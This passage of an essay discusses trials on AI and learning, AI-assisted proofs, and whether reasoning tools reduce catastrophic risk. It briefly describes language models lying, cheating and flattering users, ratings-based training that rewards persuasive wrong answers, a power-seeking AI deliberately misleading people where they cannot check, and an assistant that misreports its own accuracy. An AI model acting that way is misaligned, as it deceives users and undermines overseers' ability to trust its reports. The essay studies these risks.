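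### Trials that found no loss

Several newer trials contradict the general claim that using AI makes people less capable. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a subject such as gene editing and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI. This group scored 7.2 percentage points above the others' average of 56.3 per cent on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later it was still 3.9 points ahead and wrote better essays without AI. These gains are modest. The immediate test had five questions, so 7.2 points is about a third of one question.

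In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to solve a business problem and answer an email from their boss. Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated. With AI, the gap was 0.14. When the researchers then took the AI away and asked about the cause of the problem, people who had used it did no worse than those who hadn't. The less educated did slightly better, and much better only if they had combined heavy use of AI with sustained effort of their own. These questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, so the trial doesn't show that they could solve a new one.

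A trial with law students had a similar result. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* reports that students who used AI to bring together legal materials improved that work by 50 to 70 per cent, and also did better on a later legal analysis that everyone completed without AI.

Differences in time spent may explain part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same time limit, and the students with AI spent a little less time writing and more time reading and searching. By contrast, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a large non-randomised study of a commercial maths website, found that students spent less time on problems and learned less. The Chinese pupils also cut their time on a piece of homework from 64 minutes to 45. Time can't be the whole explanation, because Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned less without saving a significant amount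 of it.

How people use AI probably matters more. Contractor and Reyes found that students who used it as a tutor kept their gains, while those who had it write for them did not. But the second group was only 9 per cent of the AI users, probably about seven people. In a randomised trial of self-study, Anand and Idan (2026), *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found that people gained more from AI if they were good at getting useful answers from it, filtering them and checking them. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained.

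The trials suggest that people learn less when they ask for finished answers than when they ask for explanations and keep working on the problem. This supports Carter and Nielsen's distinction, although an ordinary chatbot can be used either way. Several of the trials tested people on the same day, and Contractor and Reyes waited only a week, so we don't know what ten years of use would do.

### What designers now try

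Designers are looking for ways to make the more useful habits easier. In April 2025, 56 people met in Yokohama for a workshop on tools for thought at CHI, a major human-computer interaction conference. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe several approaches in their summary of the workshop.

Some systems challenge the user. One proposal is an "ignorant co-learner", an AI with deliberately limited knowledge that points out uncertainty or conflicting views. Another lets students switch between "Tell me the answer" and "Ask me a question". Other systems help organise material. In one, the AI sorts examples into groups, describes what each group has in common and produces contrasting examples. A person corrects the descriptions. Designers are also trying to turn speech into diagrams that people can rearrange, which is the closest of these approaches to what Carter and Nielsen wanted.

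The workshop left open the difficult question of how much effort a tool should require from its users. A tool that interrupts people with questions may help them think, but employees who are paid to finish a report have little reason to use it. If the tool organises everything for them instead, it may remove the work that would have helped them understand the material. Tankelevitch and colleagues suggest that designers look for a compromise, and ask whether reflection has to be difficult to be useful.

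It is also unclear who would benefit most. In one study discussed at the workshop, students who already understood a programming problem asked the AI specific questions and did well, while the others asked vague questions and followed the AI in unproductive directions. In the Argentine trial, less educated people gained the most. The business problem in that trial needed no specialist knowledge, so the AI's suggestions may have been easier to judge.

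### Is Licklider's interim ending?

Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners only until machines could think well enough alone, and that period may be ending in parts of mathematics.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day.

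Three days after Alpöge's release, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it doesn't rely on random choices. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (November 2026) quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The researchers had verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

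Licklider wanted people to form the hypotheses and computers to do the routine work. For the spanning-tree algorithm, the AI had the ideas, and people checked and tidied them. For the Riemann hypothesis, a computer also did the checking, although Alpöge chose the problem and guided the early work.

A correct proof doesn't automatically give anyone a better understanding of prime numbers. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 47,000 hours to read a 17-million-line proof, or more than 20 years of full-time work. A 76,000-line version posted five days later would take about 210 hours. Shortening and explaining proofs is valuable because mathematicians can use an idea they understand on other problems. Carter and Nielsen would call that cognitive transformation. But AI can also help explain proofs, so people may not keep this job for long.

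Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. In fields such as lending or diplomacy, it is harder to show that advice is good, so Licklider's interim could last much longer there, even if AI gives better advice than most people.

Matuschak and Nielsen forecast in 2019 that tools for thought would matter more than artificial general intelligence over the next few decades. Seven years later, that looks wrong, because no new tool for thought has had an effect on mathematics comparable to these results. They could reply that most of the period is still to come, or that AI will help people invent much better tools. The second reply is plausible, but it would make progress in tools for thought depend largely on progress in AI. Their other reasons for choosing the field, such as its open-endedness, don't depend on the forecast.

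### Setting aims, judging and trusting

People can still decide what they want AI to do. In 2017 Victor listed the Riemann hypothesis among the things people pursue for human reasons, calling it "subcultural sport". A mathematician who wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true now has her answer, but that doesn't satisfy one who hoped to prove it herself. Carter and Nielsen anticipated this, writing that learning new ways to think would be worthwhile even if machines surpassed people at everything, just as people enjoy learning chess.

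Setting a useful aim often requires knowledge, however. If a bank employee tells an AI system to "lend more safely", the system has to decide how many good applicants to refuse in order to avoid one bad loan. The employee will notice that choice and make it herself if she understands lending, but she may miss it if she has always left the details to software.

It is hard to know when to trust an AI system's answer. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that look for knowledge with little human direction. They argue that people should trust such a system only if it has demonstrated its competence, makes claims that others can test, and behaves in intellectually responsible ways.

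A simple way for a user to test a system's competence is to check a random sample of its answers. If the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the chance of finding no errors in 30 answers is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. So if all 30 are correct, she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 10 per cent, at least for questions of the same kind. But she has to be able to recognise an error, and the hotel-review experiment suggests that people who are worse than the AI at a task often can't.

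She could use a mechanical check where one exists, as mathematicians can with Lean, or wait to see how the AI's advice turns out. Otherwise she needs specialists who can still do the work without AI. Marchal and colleagues worry that people will lose such skills, and propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect them. The trials suggest that specialists could use AI and stay competent, as long as they kept solving some problems themselves and asked for explanations more often than answers.

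## Do better thinking tools make the world safer?

A specialist who can still recognise a bad answer does little to prevent a catastrophe if nobody in power listens. The case for building thinking tools to reduce risk has three steps: better tools improve people's judgement, that judgement reaches those who make the important decisions, and those decision-makers then avoid disaster.

If each of the three steps had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding once the previous one had succeeded, the tools would prevent one in eight of the disasters that would otherwise happen. That could easily justify the cost, but it is much less than you would expect from the quality of the tools alone.

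### From better tools to fewer disasters

The link between tools and judgement has the most evidence, but it is mixed. Students who mapped arguments for twelve weeks got better at reasoning about unfamiliar subjects, but people who work with AI often do worse than the AI alone. None of these experiments tested a question like whether an AI system is safe to release, which researchers may be unable to settle for years. One reader of Forethought's work complained that AI was advancing quickly in mathematics and coding, where it gets fast feedback, but still couldn't reliably judge a paper in a field the reader didn't know. Writing for Forethought in 2024, Finnveden raised the related worry that AI might cause new problems before it could help people think about them.

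Decision-makers have to hear good judgement and recognise it before they can use it. Finnveden, again writing for Forethought, wants the organisations that first develop society-transforming AI to be impressed by epistemic tools as soon as possible, because they will have the best models and their decisions will matter most. That would help the tools reach decision-makers more directly, but nobody has shown that such tools change what these organisations decide.

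Access to an expert isn't enough either. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior military adviser to President Truman, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, and he added, "I speak as an expert in explosives". A leader who hears from several experts needs a way to tell which to believe.

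The last step requires leaders to act on what they know. Nielsen's best example of success is the protection of the ozone layer. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. Scientists took decades to discover that CFCs damaged the ozone layer, and governments then agreed to replace them. This knowledge was essential, but it helped that Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, had been looking for substitutes for more than a decade and stood to profit from the change.

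Climate change is a less encouraging example. Nielsen notes that the US government put the social cost of a tonne of carbon at roughly $50 under President Obama, less than $10 under Trump and more than $200 under Biden. Better climate models would narrow some of that disagreement, but people would still have to decide how much weight to give to future generations.

*Preliminary notes on LLM forecasting and epistemics* is more hopeful, and suggests that better reasoning could lead to fewer wars because rivals who foresee a destructive contest can often avoid it. The essay cites the long decline in human violence, but notes that the risk of conflict between large powers may be an exception. This matters because large powers are the most likely to race each other to build advanced AI. Even where violence has declined, better reasoning may not be the cause.

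Engelbart worried whether society would accept his tools, but he largely assumed that its leaders would hear and act on what the users learned. This was a natural assumption for someone starting with programmers, who can usually fix a fault themselves once they understand it. An official who understands a danger may still need two governments to agree before anything can be done about it.

### Tools for neighbours and cartels

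A negotiation aid that helps two neighbours settle a dispute about a fence could also help four cement companies fix prices. Sourbut calls collusion the dark side of coordination and warns that tools could strengthen cartels, oligarchies or hostile AI systems. Better foresight could also concentrate power. An investment fund with unusually good forecasts could spend its profits on more computing power, make even better forecasts and pull further ahead.

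Manipulators can benefit even if nobody believes them. A reader of a Forethought article pointed out that a flood of convincing fakes may lead people to conclude, correctly, that it is very hard to tell what is true. They may then stop trying, which would make tools for checking claims of little use to them.

Sourbut suggests that builders choose whom to give a tool to, provide countermeasures against misuse, and prefer designs that help good users more than bad ones. Provenance tracing seems to be such a design, since it helps writers whose sources support their claims and exposes those whose sources don't. A negotiation aid that published every agreement would be useless to a cartel, which depends on secrecy, but neighbours using it might also dislike the publicity.

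Selective distribution is harder to get right. Selling a forecasting system only to governments keeps it away from cartels but gives officials an advantage over citizens. The restriction also works only while others can't build their own version, and AI that writes code makes building one easier. Sourbut presents these as principles that people still have to work out for particular projects.

As another safeguard, *Preliminary notes* proposes that well-meaning developers use their own tools to decide whether further improvements would do more harm than good. That could work for a forecasting system with a good record on similar questions. But it restrains only developers who are willing to stop, and a tool with a hidden flaw might give them bad advice about itself.

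One of Douglas's readers worried that if the tools worked well within groups but not between them, society might divide into a few mutually hostile factions, each internally peaceful and well coordinated but wrong about something important. To avoid this, Community Notes requires support from people who usually disagree. A reliability tracker that lets each side choose its own trusted sources could make the division worse.

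### What happened with the internet

The internet gave people much of what Drexler wanted, including links between documents and a cheap way to publish criticism, but it still disappointed. The reader who raised the comparison with Douglas expected people who promote good uses of AI to have about as much influence as internet activists had.

Another reader, who had been online since the early 1990s, remembered the early internet as surprisingly cooperative, with informal rules of etiquette and reputations that mattered. The reader said the trouble began when companies started to measure engagement and Facebook learned that anger increased it. If so, the technology had helped people cooperate until its owners optimised it for engagement. But this is one person's recollection, and the early users were a small and unusual group whose habits might not have survived the arrival of everyone else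 anyway.

The same reader thought language models were at a similar early stage and already showed signs of lying, cheating and flattering their users. Commercial and military pressure could make this much worse.

Douglas replied that improving society's reasoning and coordination would be very hard, but not obviously harder than aligning powerful AI, and that the two efforts would probably complement each other. Douglas also thought people were still far from using everything the internet had made possible. Builders could test weak coordination tools now, which would make stronger ones easier to adopt later. Douglas thought some of this work might be necessary even if researchers learned to align AI, because society would still have to decide what to do with it.

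The comparison with the internet is good evidence that a powerful general technology doesn't improve collective reasoning by default. It is weaker evidence against tools built for that purpose, since two such tools, Wikipedia and Community Notes, depend on the internet. The reader who first raised the comparison was more optimistic about future AI that could negotiate better than any human expert. But the AI's developers would have to convince everyone that it wasn't subtly working for them.

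### When users can't check the answer

In its work on automated research, Forethought describes a danger it calls epistemic misalignment, in which a powerful tool steers people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. This could happen because developers need some measure of quality to improve a tool. They can check forecasts against what happens, but they have no similar test for whether a philosophical distinction clarifies a problem or merely feels satisfying. They may therefore ask users to rate the answers, and training then rewards whatever users like.

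Suppose users give a sound explanation 8 out of 10. A neater but mistaken explanation gets 9 from those who don't notice the mistake and 2 from those who do. If c is the share who notice, its average rating is

9(1 − c) + 2c = 9 − 7c.

This is higher than 8 whenever c is below one seventh, so training on these ratings would favor the mistaken explanation unless at least one user in seven could spot the mistake. Most users could probably spot a mistake about spelling, but perhaps none could spot one about consciousness.

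Forethought worries that a tool giving persuasive but wrong answers might lead people to hand over the universe to digital minds that feel nothing, or to mistreat digital minds that do feel. This could happen even if the tool had no aims of its own. An AI system that did seek power could mislead people deliberately, and only on questions where they couldn't check its answers.

Developers could use a second AI system to grade the first, but then they need to know whether the grader is right. Its small errors might shrink or grow as the process continues. Forethought has no clear solution, and recommends studying how current tools fail and working out what accuracy means when nobody knows the answer. The concern still rests mostly on an argument about future tools, but it is consistent with the experiments in which AI explanations were associated with worse results when people never learned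 the correct answers.

### How trust could lock in

Trust lock-in can happen even where the answers are known. Suppose the first popular fact-checking assistant judges 80 of every 100 yes-or-no claims correctly, and a later rival judges 95 correctly. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 23 of the 100 claims, and the rival will be right on 19 of those. A user who looked up the correct answers would soon switch, but one who asked the first assistant to settle each disagreement might be told it was right all 23 times and stay with it.

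The first assistant might be mediocre and come from a company that profits when the assistant praises itself. Or someone with a political agenda might have designed it to look neutral. Forethought considers this risk most serious for tools that track misinformation. Until now, building a good one has required editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have. As AI does more of the work, anyone with enough computing power may be able to build one.

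Forethought's remedy, open and auditable tools, would also leave a record that people could use to settle disputes about which tool to trust, so builders would have less reason to create misleading tools. In the example, an auditor would need to check only the 23 disputed claims. Organisations that can't afford to build a tool could still publish evaluations of existing ones.

Audits should work better against trust lock-in than against epistemic misalignment, because an auditor can't grade a tool's answers when nobody knows the correct ones. Audits could still reveal what a developer had trained the tool to reward. Openness also conflicts with selective distribution, since a manipulator can study a published misinformation tracker to learn how to evade it.

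### Nielsen's turn to risk

Nielsen, who helped revive interest in tools for thought, took a different route to the subject of catastrophe. He worked on AI from 2011 to 2015 and wrote a book about neural networks. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls that he attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 but declined any further involvement. Over the next few years, while working on tools for thought, he began to doubt whether he should contribute to science and technology at all.

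In 2023 Michael Nielsen set aside a few weeks to decide what he thought about the existential risk from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. It took him several months, as he explains in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). His 2024 essay on wise optimism grew out of what he calls a personal crisis.

Nielsen worries mainly that a deep understanding of nature gives people more power to do both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. He fears that someone will discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple method that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one yet, but he expects superintelligence to speed up the search. Even an AI system that faithfully obeyed its user would be dangerous if the user belonged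 to a doomsday cult.

He admits this belief relies partly on intuition, and that people with different training often find it implausible. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he mentions an acquaintance he greatly respects who thinks such recipes are extremely unlikely, and neither could prove the other wrong.

If Nielsen is right, making people more intelligent could be dangerous too. In 2024 he thought "uplift", which includes brain implants, genetic engineering and other ways to enhance human abilities, might be part of a solution but wouldn't be enough alone. In 2025 he thought it would probably increase the danger, and by 2026 he wasn't sure whether it would help or harm. He was mainly discussing changes to the brain, but the same concern applies to software that helps people make discoveries of every kind.

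A simple model shows why the effect could go either way. Let n be the number of dangerous discoveries and q the chance that society mishandles any one of them disastrously. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With ten dangerous discoveries and a 2 per cent chance of mishandling each, the chance of mishandling at least one is about 18 per cent. If better tools halve the chance for each discovery to 1 per cent but double the number of discoveries to 20, the overall risk is still about 18 per cent. If they triple the number to 30, it rises to 26 per cent. Better tools make the world safer only if they improve society's handling of dangerous knowledge by more than they speed up its discovery, and nobody has measured either effect.

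### The supply of safety

Nielsen therefore asks how a society can supply enough safety as its knowledge becomes more dangerous. He thinks markets supply safety well when customers can see the harm quickly. Airlines lose business after crashes, for example, and deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Markets do badly when the harm is slow, hard to see or falls on other people, as with asbestos and air pollution. He expects many of the dangers of superintelligence to be of this kind.

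Nielsen uses fire safety as a model for dealing with these dangers. People protect houses with safer building materials, alarms and fire codes, rather than by making matches that can't burn houses down. He cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and lost another $55 billion to fires. He doubts that making AI systems obey their users will be enough, because someone can remove the safeguards or build a system without them.

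Reasoning tools could add to this supply of safety. Nielsen observes that societies respond better when they agree on how serious a threat is, as they did with the ozone layer. A tool that helped people agree on the evidence about AI might help them respond sooner. But he thinks the danger from superintelligence is unusually hard to agree about, and says some companies are already spreading doubt because it suits them.

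Other tools can reduce danger without improving anyone's judgement. Companies that make DNA to order voluntarily check requests against a list of dangerous pathogens. Nielsen describes a system in which a screening service would check an encrypted version of the request without ever seeing the customer's design. The service would keep an encrypted record, which an independent authority could unlock with a kind of search warrant if a new disease appeared. The system is similar to Forethought's proposals for checking agreements without revealing secrets. It also fits Sourbut's preference for designs that favor good use, since honest customers keep their privacy and dangerous orders are easier to catch.

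A reader of *ASI existential risk* objected that imperfect defences like these protect humanity only temporarily, whereas an aligned superintelligence could do so permanently. Nielsen answers that other groups would build their own superintelligent systems with different aims, unless one organisation dominated the world. He would rather strengthen defences and institutions outside the AI companies, but he admits he doesn't see a complete path to success.

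Nielsen suggests that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds abilities elsewhere in society. A public database of evidence seems to pass this test more easily than a new feature for a company's chatbot. But the database may also depend on a company's models, and Nielsen says he struggles with the same problem in his own work.

### Matuschak's limits on his own inventions

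Matuschak faced the question as an inventor. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gave him many ideas for new interfaces, including one for reading. He wrote in *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* that he wanted to see artificial general intelligence in his lifetime but didn't want to live through a "debilitating catastrophe". He worried that AI was improving much faster than people's ability to deal with the harm it might do.

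In *Ethics of AI-based invention*, Matuschak (2023) recalls a friend telling him that he wasn't important enough to speed up AI noticeably. He mostly agreed about his direct effect, but thought his indirect effect could be larger because young designers follow his work and he relies on other people to turn his research into products. A startup that copied his reading interface might attract more investment to AI without sharing any of his concerns. Matuschak and Nielsen had earlier described such copying as a commercial problem for inventors, and it was now a moral problem too.

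He decided to publish or deploy an AI-based system only if he expected it to bring significant social benefit. He would avoid hype and would not work on systems that could easily become weapons, cause disastrous accidents or directly replace many workers. He accepted that this ruled out self-driving cars for the time being, even though they might save lives, because he wanted better protection for the drivers who would lose their jobs. He also planned to involve the public in decisions about deploying his first AI project, and to withdraw it if they wanted him to.

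These commitments are about avoiding harm. Matuschak didn't argue that a better reading tool would help prevent a catastrophe, and he had not yet found an AI safety project that suited his interests and abilities. He also noted that much safety research makes AI more capable. His essay still influenced the debate about risk. Nielsen says it inspired him to start his own essay on wise optimism.

Matuschak was not very worried about making an AI tool for three friends. A tool that small would probably not attract imitators or investors, but it could help prevent a catastrophe only if those friends had some influence over the decisions that mattered.
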